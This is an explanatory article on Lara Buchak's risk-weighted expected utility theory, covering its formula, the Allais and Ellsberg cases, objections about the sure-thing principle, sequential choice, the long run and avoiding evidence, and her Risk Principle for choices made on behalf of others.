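# Lara Buchak on risk-weighted expected utility and risk aversion in longtermist priorities

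## What is risk-weighted expected utility?

Lara Buchak is a philosopher at Princeton University who works on decision theory, ethics and the philosophy of religion. She developed risk-weighted expected utility (REU), a theory of rational choice on which a person may give the worse outcomes of a decision more weight than their probabilities alone would. The standard theory, expected utility, does not allow this. Buchak has also applied REU to climate policy and other choices made on behalf of people whose attitudes to risk we do not know. In work on charity, she has used it to consider whether a risk-averse donor should help people now or try to make human extinction less likely.

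Buchak received her first degree, in philosophy and mathematics, from Harvard in 2003 and her doctorate from Princeton in 2009, according to the author note on the bookseller Abbey's page for *Risk and Rationality*. That book, the full statement of REU, appeared in 2013 while she was teaching at Berkeley. She returned to Princeton as a professor in 2020, as the philosophy blog Leiter Reports announced in *Buchak from Berkeley to Princeton*.

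### From expected utility to REU

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of acts, states and outcomes. A state is a way the world might turn out to be, and an act assigns an outcome to each state. In one of Buchak's examples, the act is going to the beach, which is unpleasant if the weather is cold, acceptable if it is warm and great if it is hot. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, and both the order of the numbers and the gaps between them matter. Suppose the utilities here are 2, 3 and 6. The person also has a probability for each state, which in this tradition means her degree of belief. Suppose these are 0.2 for cold, 0.4 for warm and 0.4 for hot.

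The expected utility (EU) of an act is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. For the beach this comes to 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4. According to EU theory, a rational person always prefers the act with the higher EU, so she would trade the beach for any certain outcome worth more than 4, but not for one worth less.

One can reach the same number by climbing from the worst outcome to the best. The beach guarantees a utility of 2. With probability 0.8 (warm or hot) it brings at least 1 more, and with probability 0.4 (hot) it brings a further 3. So the total is 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4. Nothing has changed in the arithmetic, but an assumption has come into view, namely that a gain with probability 0.8 must count for exactly 0.8 of its size. Buchak drops it. In her theory each person has a risk function, r, which turns the probability of a gain into the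 weight the gain receives. For an act whose outcomes run from x₁, the worst, to xₙ, the best, the formula is

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂) × (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + r(p₃) × (u(x₃) − u(x₂)) + … + r(pₙ) × (u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)),

where u is utility and pᵢ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as xᵢ. The risk function must give 0 for a probability of 0 and 1 for a probability of 1, and it must never fall as the probability rises.

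If r(p) = p², the 0.8 chance of one more unit gets a weight of 0.64, and the 0.4 chance of three more gets 0.16. The beach is then worth 2 + 0.64 + 0.48 = 3.12, compared with its EU of 4. Rearranging the sum gives a weighted average of the three days' utilities. The cold day, with a probability of 0.2, gets a weight of 0.36. The warm day, with a probability of 0.4, gets 0.48, and the hot day, also with a probability of 0.4, gets only 0.16. The weights still add up to 1, but the two worse days get more weight than their probabilities and the hot day gets less.

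Buchak calls a person risk-avoidant if her risk function is strictly convex, as p² is. As the probability of getting a benefit falls, the weight she gives it falls more than proportionally. A concave function, such as the square root of p, gives the opposite attitude, which Buchak calls risk-inclined. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to EU, so EU theory is a special case of REU. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) gives an example in which people with these three attitudes value a gamble differently, even though they agree on how good and how likely each outcome is. A man can take a dull, stable job with a utility of 4, or join a start-up that has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). The start-up's EU is 4.01, so an EU maximiser narrowly prefers to join it. With r(p)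 = p², its value is 3.10 and he takes the stable job. With the square root, its value is 4.88, well above the stable job's 4, so he joins the start-up.

At one extreme, a person whose r is zero for every probability below one picks the act with the best worst outcome, a rule known as maximin. At the other, a person whose r is one for every probability above zero considers only the best outcome of each act. Whatever the shape of r, the value of a gamble always lies between the utilities of its worst and best outcomes. If r increases throughout, shifting probability from a worse outcome to a better one also always improves the gamble.

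### Two reasons for turning down a gamble

Someone is risk-averse in a good, such as money, if she prefers gambles in which the possible amounts are less spread out. Most people would rather have $50 than a coin flip between nothing and $100, though both pay $50 on average. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak imagines two people who share this preference. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob enjoys the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of $50 than risk getting nothing for a chance at $100. Buchak calls Alice's reason local because it concerns each outcome separately, and Bob's global because it concerns the minimum and spread of the gamble as a whole.

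EU theory can represent Alice's reason for preferring $50 to the coin flip, but not Bob's. If an EU maximiser prefers $50 to the flip, then u($50) must be greater than half of u($0) plus half of u($100), so the step from $0 to $50 adds more utility than the step from $50 to $100. Her marginal utility diminishes, meaning that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. An EU theorist has to ascribe the same declining interest in money to Bob, even though he would deny it. REU represents the two reasons separately. Alice has a curved utility function, while Bob may have a straight one together with a convex risk function. If his risk function is r(p) = p², he values the coin flip at a quarter of the way from $0 to $100, which is $25.

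An EU theorist can reply that utility only summarises a person's preferences. Many philosophers and economists hold this view, and define utility as whatever quantity a person acts as if she were maximising the average of. On this view, Bob's own account of how much he values money is irrelevant, and the curved function describes his choice accurately. Buchak responds by looking at more of his choices. A utility function fitted to one preference implies others, and people turn out not to have them.

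She draws here on a theorem that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000. Rabin proved that an EU maximiser who would turn down a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum. A similar problem arises even if she turns down small bets only within a limited range of wealth. If she rejects a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $105 whenever her lifetime wealth is below $350,000, then at $340,000 she must turn down a coin flip between losing $4,000 and gaining $635,670. A utility curve that bends enough to explain caution over a hundred dollars becomes absurdly flat over thousands. Bob, with linear utility and r(p) = p², avoids this problem. He refuses the flip between −$100 and $110, which has a value of −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −47.5 for him, but he will risk $1,000 on a coin flip if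 he stands to gain more than $3,000.

Buchak argues that the risk function r represents how a person chooses between making sure of something fairly good and keeping open the chance of something much better. This is distinct from both desire, which utility represents, and belief, which probability represents. Bob is not a pessimist, since he thinks heads exactly as likely as tails, and he does not want less risk in the way he wants more money. Someone who knows what he wants and how likely each act is to bring it about must still make this choice, as part of working out the means to his ends. On her account, the EU maximiser makes it too, by choosing r(p) = p, and the claim that everybody must choose likewise needs an argument.

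### The Allais paradox

Rabin's argument relies on a whole pattern of choices, but in 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais had already found a case that involves only two. In the first, a person chooses between a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million, winning nothing otherwise. In the second, she chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the 10% chance of $5 million in the first choice, because the odds are nearly the same and the prize is much larger. In the second, they take the certain $1 million because the gamble might leave them with nothing.

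No utility function makes both preferences maximise EU. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring the 10% chance of $5 million requires

0.10 × u(5) + 0.90 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1) + 0.89 × u(0),

which simplifies to 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1). Preferring the sure million requires

u(1) > 0.89 × u(1) + 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0),

which simplifies to 0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0). The two results contradict each other whatever numbers one puts in, so it does not help to suppose that the person finds the second million less exciting than the first.

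There is no contradiction for an REU maximiser. Let utility be the square root of the prize in millions of dollars, and let r(p) = p². Winning nothing then has a utility of 0, $1 million has a utility of 1, and $5 million has a utility of about 2.236. The mixed gamble offers a 0.99 chance of at least $1 million and a 0.10 chance of $5 million. Its REU is 0.9801 × 1 + 0.01 × 1.236, or about 0.992, which is slightly less than the REU of 1 for a sure $1 million.

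| Gamble | EU | REU with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 89% chance of $1 million, 10% of $5 million, 1% of nothing | 1.114 | 0.992 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.224 | 0.022 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.110 | 0.012 |

The EU maximiser with this utility function takes the mixed gamble and the 10% chance of $5 million. The REU maximiser takes the sure million and the 10% chance of $5 million, as most people do. More generally, Buchak says that a person can have both of these preferences only if r(0.11) − r(0.10) is smaller than 1 − r(0.99). That is, raising a chance from 99% to certainty has to count for more than raising it from 10% to 11%. If r(p) = p², the two differences are 0.0199 and 0.0021, so the step to certainty counts for more than nine times as much. If r(p) = p, both are 0.01, which again shows that an EU maximiser can't have both preferences.

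A convex risk function alone does not produce the Allais choices, however. With r(p) = p², they appear only if $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much as $1 million. If utility is proportional to dollars, the ratio is 5, the mixed gamble scores about 1.02 times as much as the sure million, and the risk-avoidant person chooses the gamble. In this example the Allais choices require both diminishing marginal utility and risk-avoidance, and an advantage of REU is that one can state how much each contributes.

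### Older theories and what Buchak added

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), Buchak's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts the challenges to EU into four: infinite or unbounded values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. REU is one of several responses to the last. Some philosophers keep EU and describe the outcomes more finely. On this view, the person who gambles away a sure million ends up with nothing *and regret*, which is worse than nothing alone, and including the regret removes the conflict between the Allais choices and EU. Allais himself kept expected utility as one ingredient and added a term for the riskiness of the gamble, based on how widely its utilities spread and how lopsided they are. Riskiness then becomes a good or bad feature to trade off against the average. Under REU, the person cares about the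 same outcomes as under EU and only adds them up differently, so riskiness is not a separate feature to weigh.

Given the probabilities, Buchak's formula is the same as one the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982. He called his theory anticipated utility, though it is now usually known as rank-dependent utility. In it, the weight of an outcome depends both on its probability and on its place in the ranking from worst to best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts several other theories in the same family, including Menahem Yaari's dual theory and the cumulative version of prospect theory, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of how people actually choose.

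Buchak's first addition is an account of where the probabilities come from. Quiggin took them as given, like the odds on a roulette wheel. Choquet expected utility, a related theory from David Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa, does without them and attaches weights directly to events. A weight of 0.3 on rain in someone's decisions therefore doesn't show whether she thinks rain unlikely or thinks it fairly likely and discounts it. Buchak wanted to separate belief from attitude to risk, and in *Risk and Rationality* she proved a representation theorem that does so. Such a theorem lists conditions on preferences and shows that anyone who meets them chooses as if applying a certain formula. Hers derives from the preferences a unique probability function, a unique risk function and a utility function that is fixed except for its zero point and unit, which can vary as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

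Briggs (2015), in a review of *Risk and Rationality*, points out that Buchak's theorem inherits weaknesses from the framework that the statistician Leonard Savage built for EU in 1954. It requires preferences over an implausibly rich set of acts, and it doesn't allow for cases in which the act itself changes the probabilities of the states. These weaknesses give no reason to prefer EU to REU, because EU theories built on Savage's framework share them. Briggs sees them as a research problem, since other foundations for EU exist and someone might adapt one for REU.

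Buchak's other addition is the claim that these preferences are rational. Most economists who worked on rank-dependent models wanted to predict behaviour, and many could accept that the behaviour was a mistake. Buchak holds that a person who makes the Allais choices is not necessarily mistaken, even though the choices violate the sure-thing principle. Under this axiom of Savage's theory, a state in which two acts have the same outcome should not affect the choice between them.

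### When the probabilities are unknown

So far every state has had a sharp probability, but often the evidence does not supply one. Economists call this situation ambiguity. The standard example is Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn, which holds 90 balls, 30 red and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet $100 on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests that they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests that they think it is less likely, so no single set of probabilities fits both. Both favoured bets have known odds. A preference for known over unknown probabilities is called ambiguity aversion. It differs from risk-avoidance, which concerns how much weight to give an outcome once its probability is settled.

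A common way to model ambiguity is to use several sets of probabilities instead of one. Suppose the beachgoer has heard conflicting forecasts. On the sunniest, the probabilities of cold, warm and hot weather are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the trip has an EU of 4.7. On the gloomiest, they are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the EU is 3.3. A rule called α-maximin gives a weight of α to the highest EU and 1 − α to the lowest. If α is 0.25, the trip is worth 0.25 × 4.7 + 0.75 × 3.3 = 3.65. Any α below one half makes her averse to ambiguity. The same rule with the same α also accounts for the choices in Ellsberg's urn example. If the $100 has a utility of 1, a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on black 1/6, while "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 and "red or yellow" 1/2.

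A person can also be risk-avoidant. With r(p) = p², the trip has an REU of 3.89 on the sunny forecast and 2.61 on the gloomy one, and combining these with the same α gives 2.93. Risk-avoidance and the attitude represented by α both lower the trip's value, and a person could have either without the other.

In *A unified treatment of risk and ambiguity within a rank-dependent framework* (2025), Buchak combines risk and ambiguity in a single rank-dependent theory. A decision-maker first assigns each event an "as-if" probability. These probabilities add up in the ordinary way for events she finds unambiguous but need not for events she finds ambiguous, and the gap expresses her attitude to ambiguity. She then applies her risk function to the as-if probabilities and proceeds as in REU. Suppose the beachgoer's as-if probability is 0.3 for hot weather and 0.5 for weather that is not hot. These add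 up to 0.8, and the missing 0.2 reflects her ambiguity aversion. Suppose also that her as-if probability for warm or hot weather is 0.75. Without risk-avoidance, the trip is worth 2 + 0.75 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.65, exactly as under α-maximin. With r(p) = p², it is worth 2 + 0.5625 + 0.27, or about 2.83. This is slightly less than the 2.93 above because here she squares the probabilities after allowing for ambiguity instead of before.

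Van Oosten and Wang (2025), in *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source*, trace the form of this model to a 1995 paper by Tversky and Craig Fox and credit Buchak with a recent set of axioms for it. In their own axioms, they assume a set of events with agreed probabilities, such as draws from a fair lottery, and measure ambiguous events against it. For example, if a bet on hot weather is exactly as attractive as a lottery ticket with a 30% chance of the same prize, the "matching probability" of hot weather is 0.3. Buchak does not need to assume the agreed probabilities, but she makes the existence of such matches an axiom, whereas Van Oosten and Wang derive it from weaker conditions. Her result is that judgements of probability, attitudes to ambiguity, attitudes to risk and utilities are four distinct features of a person's preferences.

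Separating attitudes to risk from attitudes to ambiguity leaves open whether both are rational. Buchak discusses both in "Taking Risks, With and Without Probabilities", which PhilPeople lists as forthcoming in *Noûs*. She starts from her defence of REU, on which the permitted attitudes to known risks are different and equally good strategies for taking the means to one's ends. She also considers the separate complaint that EU is too restrictive about ambiguity. Accepting her defence of REU does not commit anyone to that complaint. Miriam Schoenfield, for instance, has argued that ambiguity aversion lacks a good practical motive. A philosopher who agreed with her could still be an REU theorist, with a convex risk function and as-if probabilities that always add up to 1.

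## Is it rational to give worse outcomes extra weight?

Buchak's case for REU rests on her view that people's aims and beliefs do not fully determine which means they should choose. Their aims and beliefs do require them to prefer an act that does better than another in some state and worse in none. Usually, though, each act does better in some states, and people have to decide how much improvement in the good cases makes up for a loss in the bad ones. EU theory sets this tradeoff by probability alone, while REU leaves it partly up to the person choosing.

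Bob, with his linear utility and r(p) = p², would refuse to bet $1 on a fair coin at even odds. Arif Ahmed calculates in a 2016 review of *Risk and Rationality* that someone with these attitudes would find the bet acceptable if the possible loss were cut by 67 cents or the possible prize raised by $2. A dollar in the worse half of the gamble counts three times as much for Bob as a dollar in the better half. Buchak thinks an EU maximiser has no grounds for calling this a failure to pursue money. She counts both Bob's greater prudence and the EU maximiser's greater willingness to take risks as virtues.

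Buchak holds that every possible improvement must count for something, so the risk function r has to rise throughout. Maximin fails this test because it ignores improvements to any outcome but the worst. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) shows that even extreme caution can pass the test. If the weights run to infinity instead of stopping at 1, the worst outcome can take priority over all the others while an improvement to any outcome still makes the gamble better. Means-ends reasoning therefore doesn't limit how cautious a person may be, and anyone who finds extreme caution foolish needs another argument against it.

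### The sure-thing principle

Savage illustrated his principle with a businessman who is wondering whether to buy a property before an election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy now, without knowing who will win. More exactly, if two acts have the same outcome unless some event occurs, a person's preference between them should match the one she would have if she knew the event had occurred.

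This example shows how REU breaks the principle. A ticket gives an even chance of 5 or nothing, where the numbers are utilities. With r(p) = p², it is worth 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, so a person prefers it to a sure 1. Now suppose she must choose between them before a fair coin is tossed, and she gets her choice only if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she gets 1 regardless. Choosing the ticket gives her a 25% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of 1 and a 25% chance of 5, which is worth 0.5625 × 1 + 0.0625 × 4 = 0.8125. Choosing the 1 gives her 1 for certain. She therefore chooses the 1, although her choice matters only if the coin lands heads, and in that case she would rather have the ticket.

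The coin toss halves both the chance of the top prize and the chance of getting nothing. Her weight for the top prize falls to a quarter of what it was, from 0.25 to 0.0625, while her weight for getting nothing falls by less than half, from 0.75 to 0.4375. The Allais choices have the same structure, with an 89% chance of a common outcome in place of tails.

REU keeps a weaker condition, state-wise dominance: if one act is at least as good as another in every state, and better in some state with positive probability, a person must prefer it. REU also keeps the sure-thing principle for acts that rank the states in the same order from worst to best. Ahmed thinks that whatever makes state-wise dominance attractive also supports the full principle. He argues that if you prefer one lottery ticket to another, you should prefer a coin toss for the first ticket to a coin toss for the second, when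 tails brings the same thing either way. Buchak answers that "heads" includes both a state in which the ticket wins and one in which it loses, and in the losing state the sure 1 would have been better. The person is comparing whole distributions of outcomes, and her preferences given heads and given tails need not settle that comparison. Ahmed replies that this only identifies where they disagree. That seems right, but it also means that the full principle cannot serve as a neutral premise against REU.

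Briggs, in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015), makes a more practical complaint. EU maximisers can break a decision into parts, give each part a value and then ignore its details. In Briggs's example, someone is deciding whether to buy a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping, which may contain an unwelcome additive. An EU maximiser can replace all the cursed cases with their average. An REU maximiser often can't, because the value of each part depends on the other parts. The ticket above is worth 1.25 on its own, but inside the coin toss it contributes only as much as a sure 0.75 on heads would.

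In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2015) replies that simplifying still works when one group of states is worse than all the rest, as the cursed cases are in Briggs's example. The trouble in the coin toss arises because the tails payoff of 1 falls between the ticket's two prizes. If tails paid 5 or more, the ticket would be equivalent to a sure 2.08 whatever the exact payment. Buchak suggests that this matches good sense, since a buyer ought to think about the curse before the topping. Still, she grants that REU maximisers find it harder to simplify their decisions, and many real choices do not divide neatly into a bad part and a good part.

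In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Pettigrew (2015) tried to show that the dispute is unnecessary, because EU can accommodate every preference that REU can. He redescribed each outcome as that outcome *within a particular gamble* and gave it a new utility, which is the old utility multiplied by the weight REU gives the outcome and divided by the outcome's probability. Suppose a gamble has a 30% chance of utility 3, a 30% chance of 5 and a 40% chance of 6. With r(p) = p², its REU is 4.14. The new utilities are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, and their probability-weighted average is also 4.14.

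Buchak had doubted that any such redescription could be consistent without being flexible enough to fit anything. She concedes that Pettigrew found one, but objects that the new numbers do not measure anything recognisable. Here the best outcome gets the lowest value. Worse, the order of the new values depends on where one puts the zero of the original scale, although the choice of zero is supposed to make no difference.

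| Original utilities (worst, middle, best) | Redescribed utilities | Redescribed order, highest first |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6 | 5.1, 5.5, 2.4 | middle, worst, best |
| 0, 2, 3 | 0, 2.2, 1.2 | middle, best, worst |
| −2, 0, 1 | −3.4, 0, 0.4 | best, middle, worst |

All three rows represent the same preferences. This may be tolerable to someone who thinks utility is only a device for summarising choices, but it is a serious problem for anyone who thinks there is a fact about which of these outcomes the person likes more.

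Pettigrew also argued that an REU maximiser makes needlessly bad estimates. Suppose she can bet on heads or on tails, for 100 or nothing, or take a sure 50. With r(p) = p², she values the three options at 25, 25 and 50, while an EU maximiser values each at 50. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet turns out to be worth 100 and the other 0, so the squared errors add up to 6,250 for her and 5,000 for the EU maximiser. Buchak replies that the value of an act ranks it as a means and was never meant as a forecast, and that counting errors about good and bad outcomes equally assumes the neutrality in dispute. But she concedes that an REU maximiser can't describe herself as trying to estimate, in the ordinary sense of accuracy, how well her acts will turn out.

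Pettigrew has since changed position. *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022) rejects EU as the correct theory of rational choice and defends REU against a further objection, which concerns sequences of choices.

### Choices in sequence

His example is a birdwatcher, Sheila, who enjoys each new species as much as the last. On Monday she chooses between two reserves for Wednesday. One offers 49 new species for certain. The other offers 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has, and she thinks the two equally likely. On Tuesday she faces the same choice for Thursday, except that the gamble now yields 100 if the migration *has* started and none if it has not. With r(p) = p², each gamble is worth 25 to her, so she takes the safe trip twice and sees 98 species. If she had gambled twice, she would have seen 100 whether or not the migration had started.

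If she knows on Monday that both choices are coming, she can work backwards. If she takes the safe trip first, a second safe trip gives her a total of 98, while a gamble gives her 49 or 149, which is worth only 74 to her. So she would play safe again. If she gambles first, a safe second trip leaves her with 49 or 149, while a second gamble guarantees 100. So she would gamble again. Her choice on Monday is therefore between 98 and 100, and she gambles to get the 100. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice, in which a person predicts what she will do later and picks the best first step given that prediction. A naive chooser starts on whichever plan looks best without asking whether she will finish it. A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and carries it out even if she would later prefer to change it.

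If Tuesday's choice comes as a surprise, no planning can help, and Sheila sees 98 species. Pettigrew replies that an EU maximiser can also make two choices that together guarantee a loss. She might accept one bet on Monday, learn something that changes her beliefs, and then accept another on Tuesday. Nobody thinks that this makes her irrational. The comparison is imperfect, because Sheila learns nothing about the birds between Monday and Tuesday. An EU maximiser with fixed beliefs would gamble both times and see 100 species, even without foreseeing the second choice. So she has an advantage over Sheila in unforeseen sequences. It doesn't follow that Sheila's Monday choice was a mistake, given the options she knew about then.

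### The long run

Most people do foresee that they will face many more risky choices. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused a coin flip between winning $200 and losing $100 but said he would accept a hundred of them. EU theory cannot easily make sense of both answers, because if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way, the theory requires him to refuse the hundred too. REU can easily make sense of both. In units of $100, his choice about the single bet is equivalent to one between a sure 1 and an even chance of 0 or 3. The table gives the value of several such gambles, taken together, for two degrees of risk-avoidance.

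| Number of gambles | Sure alternative | EU | REU, r(p) = p² | REU, r(p) = p⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.09 | 1.63 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 12.4 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 141.5 | 132.6 |

With r(p) = p², the REU of a gamble equals the average result of playing it twice and keeping the worse score. The worse score is usually 0 for a single gamble, but over a hundred independent gambles the wins and losses mostly cancel out, so even the worse of two totals tends to be close to 150. A person with this risk function who judges each gamble separately will refuse all hundred and end up with 100. Yet she would prefer the whole series to that 100, because the series has less than one chance in 2,000 of leaving her worse off.

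In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, Thoma (2019) turns this success of REU into an objection. Every small risk a person takes is one of thousands in her life. If she is resolute and tries to decide as she would with all those choices in view, she will accept each favourable small gamble, as an EU maximiser would. One of Thoma's everyday examples is a train that is sometimes quicker than cycling and sometimes late. With the utilities in the table, a resolute person with r(p) = p² will cycle if she plans two commutes at a time and take the train if she plans three. If a defender of REU lets people group their choices however they like, the same risk function fits both someone who always cycles and someone who never does, so it gives little guidance and no longer represents a settled character trait.

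In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson proves a version of the convergence that Thoma relied on. If one option has a higher expected value than another and r is continuous, an REU maximiser will prefer enough repetitions of the first to the same number of repetitions of the second. A long enough series of other risky choices has the same effect. But the number of choices required may be more than anyone faces in a lifetime. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can spend $50 on surgery that is certain to cure one person of blindness, or on lobbying that has a 1% chance of curing 101 people. Lobbying has a slightly higher expected value, 1.01 cures against 1. With r(p) = p², a donor would have to face this choice about 320,000 times before REU maximisation favoured lobbying.

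Another exception is a choice between options with equal expected value, such as a sure 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2. The risk-avoidant person prefers the safe option however often she faces the choice. A hundred of those coin flips are worth about 94 to her, compared with 100 for a hundred safe options. REU and EU can also disagree when the stakes are high enough, however many small gambles lie ahead. Wilkinson points out that a correct theory matters most in such high-stakes choices, such as whether to start a war.

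This answers the objection that REU and EU are the same in practice, but it doesn't restore all the examples Buchak used to motivate her theory. Bob's preference for $50 over a coin flip for $100 is still defensible, because the two have equal expected value. If the prize were $120 and he expected many similar offers, he would have to explain why he refuses. The Allais choices are less vulnerable to this problem, since few people are offered a million dollars more than once. Wilkinson suggests that ordinary caution about repeated small risks could come from a more sharply curved risk function. The last column of the table shows a problem with that suggestion. Someone with r(p) = p⁵ does turn down ten of the gambles taken together, but she also values a single even chance of 3 at only 0.09, and she would be just as extreme in her caution about a large decision she faces only once.

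### Refusing free evidence

An expected utility maximiser never has a reason to pay to avoid information that might bear on her choice, because she can always ignore it and do what she was going to do. In her 2010 paper *Instrumental Rationality, Epistemic Rationality, and Evidence-Gathering*, Buchak pointed out that a risk-avoidant person may have such a reason.

In the example of the ticket and the coin, the person chooses, before the toss, a sure 1 over taking the ticket if the coin lands heads. Suppose someone offers to tell her for free how the coin has landed before she chooses. If she hears "heads", she will take the ticket, since it is then worth 1.25 to her. If she hears "tails", she gets 1 whatever she does. Accepting the offer therefore amounts to taking the gamble, which is worth 0.8125 to her. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and declines, and she would give up as much as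 0.1875 to avoid learning the result.

Buchak defends her. The news that the coin landed heads is true, but acting on it may still turn out worse for her, because half the time the ticket then pays nothing. Before the toss, the information isn't worth that risk to her. Afterwards she will see things differently, and Buchak holds that neither point of view is the correct one. Ahmed finds this very hard to accept, because she knows in advance that, whatever she hears, she will be glad, or at least not sorry, to have heard it. He compares her to someone who avoids a first glass of wine because they know it will make them want a second, and he thinks her foreseeable change of mind is just as much a defect.

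Briggs sharpens the objection by adding a free bonus of 0.1 to the news. The person still declines, because the gamble plus the bonus is worth 0.9125. But she could have accepted the news and the bonus and then taken the sure option, which would have given her 1.1 for certain. Buchak replies that whether this is irrational depends on what an agent is. If a person is a series of momentary selves, each able to choose only for itself, then no self ever has the option of 1.1. The outcome resembles a game in which two players each do their best and reach a result both would like to improve on, which is unfortunate, but neither has been irrational. If a person is instead a single agent who acts over time, she can be resolute, accept the news and the bonus, and stick to the sure option. Buchak concedes that an REU theorist cannot combine sophisticated choice with the view that a person is answerable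 for how her choices turn out as a whole.

Resoluteness solves the problem of evidence, but Thoma also assumed it in deriving the convergence with EU. A defender of REU who adopts it has to accept that many small, favourable risks are worth taking. One who prefers sophisticated choice has to accept that people may rationally pay not to know things. Sophisticated choice does not fully avoid the convergence either, since Wilkinson shows that sophisticated choosers also come to agree with EU early in a long enough series. The resolute position seems easier to accept, with risk-avoidance mainly affecting large, rare or long-shot decisions.

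In *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if Buchak's kind of risk-avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable from the standpoint of forming accurate beliefs, and not only practically wise. Evidence sometimes misleads, and a person who gives extra weight to worse outcomes can do the same with the possibility of ending up further from the truth. Someone convinced that an ideal inquirer never turns down free evidence therefore has a new reason to reject REU. Campbell-Moore and Salow, however, describe this kind of risk-avoidance as widespread and intuitively rational, and a reader who agrees could instead question whether an ideal inquirer must always accept free evidence.

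## How much risk may we take on behalf of other people?

In the choices discussed so far, the person who takes the risk also bears any loss. But doctors, charities and governments take risks for other people, whose attitudes to risk may differ from their own. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) starts with an acquaintance who has hurt his shoulder and is in moderate pain. The cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but would reduce the pain of a pulled muscle to mild. You could reasonably choose either for your own shoulder. Buchak thinks you should choose ice for the acquaintance, whatever you would choose for yourself, because you don't know that he would accept the risk of heat.

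She generalises this into the Risk Principle. When we choose for another person, we should use his attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. Someone who applied heat would deserve criticism even if the injury turned out to be a spasm, and even if the acquaintance would have done the same.

Not every rational attitude is reasonable. Decision theorists traditionally count people as rational if their preferences and beliefs are coherent. A person can coherently prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, but this preference ignores what is valuable. Similarly, someone who never drives for fear of an accident, and so misses many good things, may have a coherent risk function. Buchak would still call her unreasonable for giving the worst case too much weight.

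In a later paper, Buchak puts the limit near caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, though she draws no exact line. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, calculates that the risk function at this limit has r(0.5) = 1/6, because 1 − r(0.5) must equal 5 × r(0.5). The worse half counts three times as much if r(p) = p², which is within the limit, and 31 times as much if r(p) = p⁵.

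Suppose intense pain has a utility of 0, moderate pain 4, mild pain 6 and relief 12. Heat then has an EU of 6 and ice an EU of 5, so an EU maximiser would apply heat. With r(0.5) = 1/6, heat is worth 2 and ice about 4.33, so ice is better. The default still favours heat when a spasm is likely enough. If r(p) is roughly p^2.585, which gives 1/6 at p = 0.5, heat becomes the better choice once the probability of a spasm exceeds about 66%, compared with 43% for an EU maximiser.

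No similar default exists for tastes. If you are buying ice cream for someone and don't know whether he likes chocolate or vanilla, it would help to learn that most people prefer chocolate. Buchak argues that learning that most people would risk the heat would not help in the same way if a sizeable minority would refuse. She explains the difference by what you would have to say to the person afterwards. If ice fails to help a spasm, you can answer that heat might have caused intense pain. If heat inflames a pulled muscle, it sounds irresponsible to answer that it might have brought relief. You owe a stronger justification to someone who ends up in a worse state, but you still owe some justification to someone who ends up in a better one, so the default is not maximin.

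### From one person to a whole society

Buchak uses the Risk Principle to argue for a view about how a society should distribute benefits. Philosophers often approach this question by imagining someone who chooses between social arrangements from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which position in society she will occupy. Her choice is then like a choice between gambles. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that she has an equal chance of being each person and maximises EU. She therefore picks the arrangement with the highest average utility, as a utilitarian would. The philosopher John Rawls denied that she could assign probabilities and thought she should use maximin. This supports his difference principle, which permits the better off to have advantages only if the worst off also benefit.

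Buchak keeps Harsanyi's equal probabilities and his assumption that everyone agrees on how good each position is for the person in it. She doesn't argue for either, so a follower of Rawls could object at this point. Her chooser maximises REU, using the default risk function from the Risk Principle. The result is relative prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off than others, though everyone's interests count.

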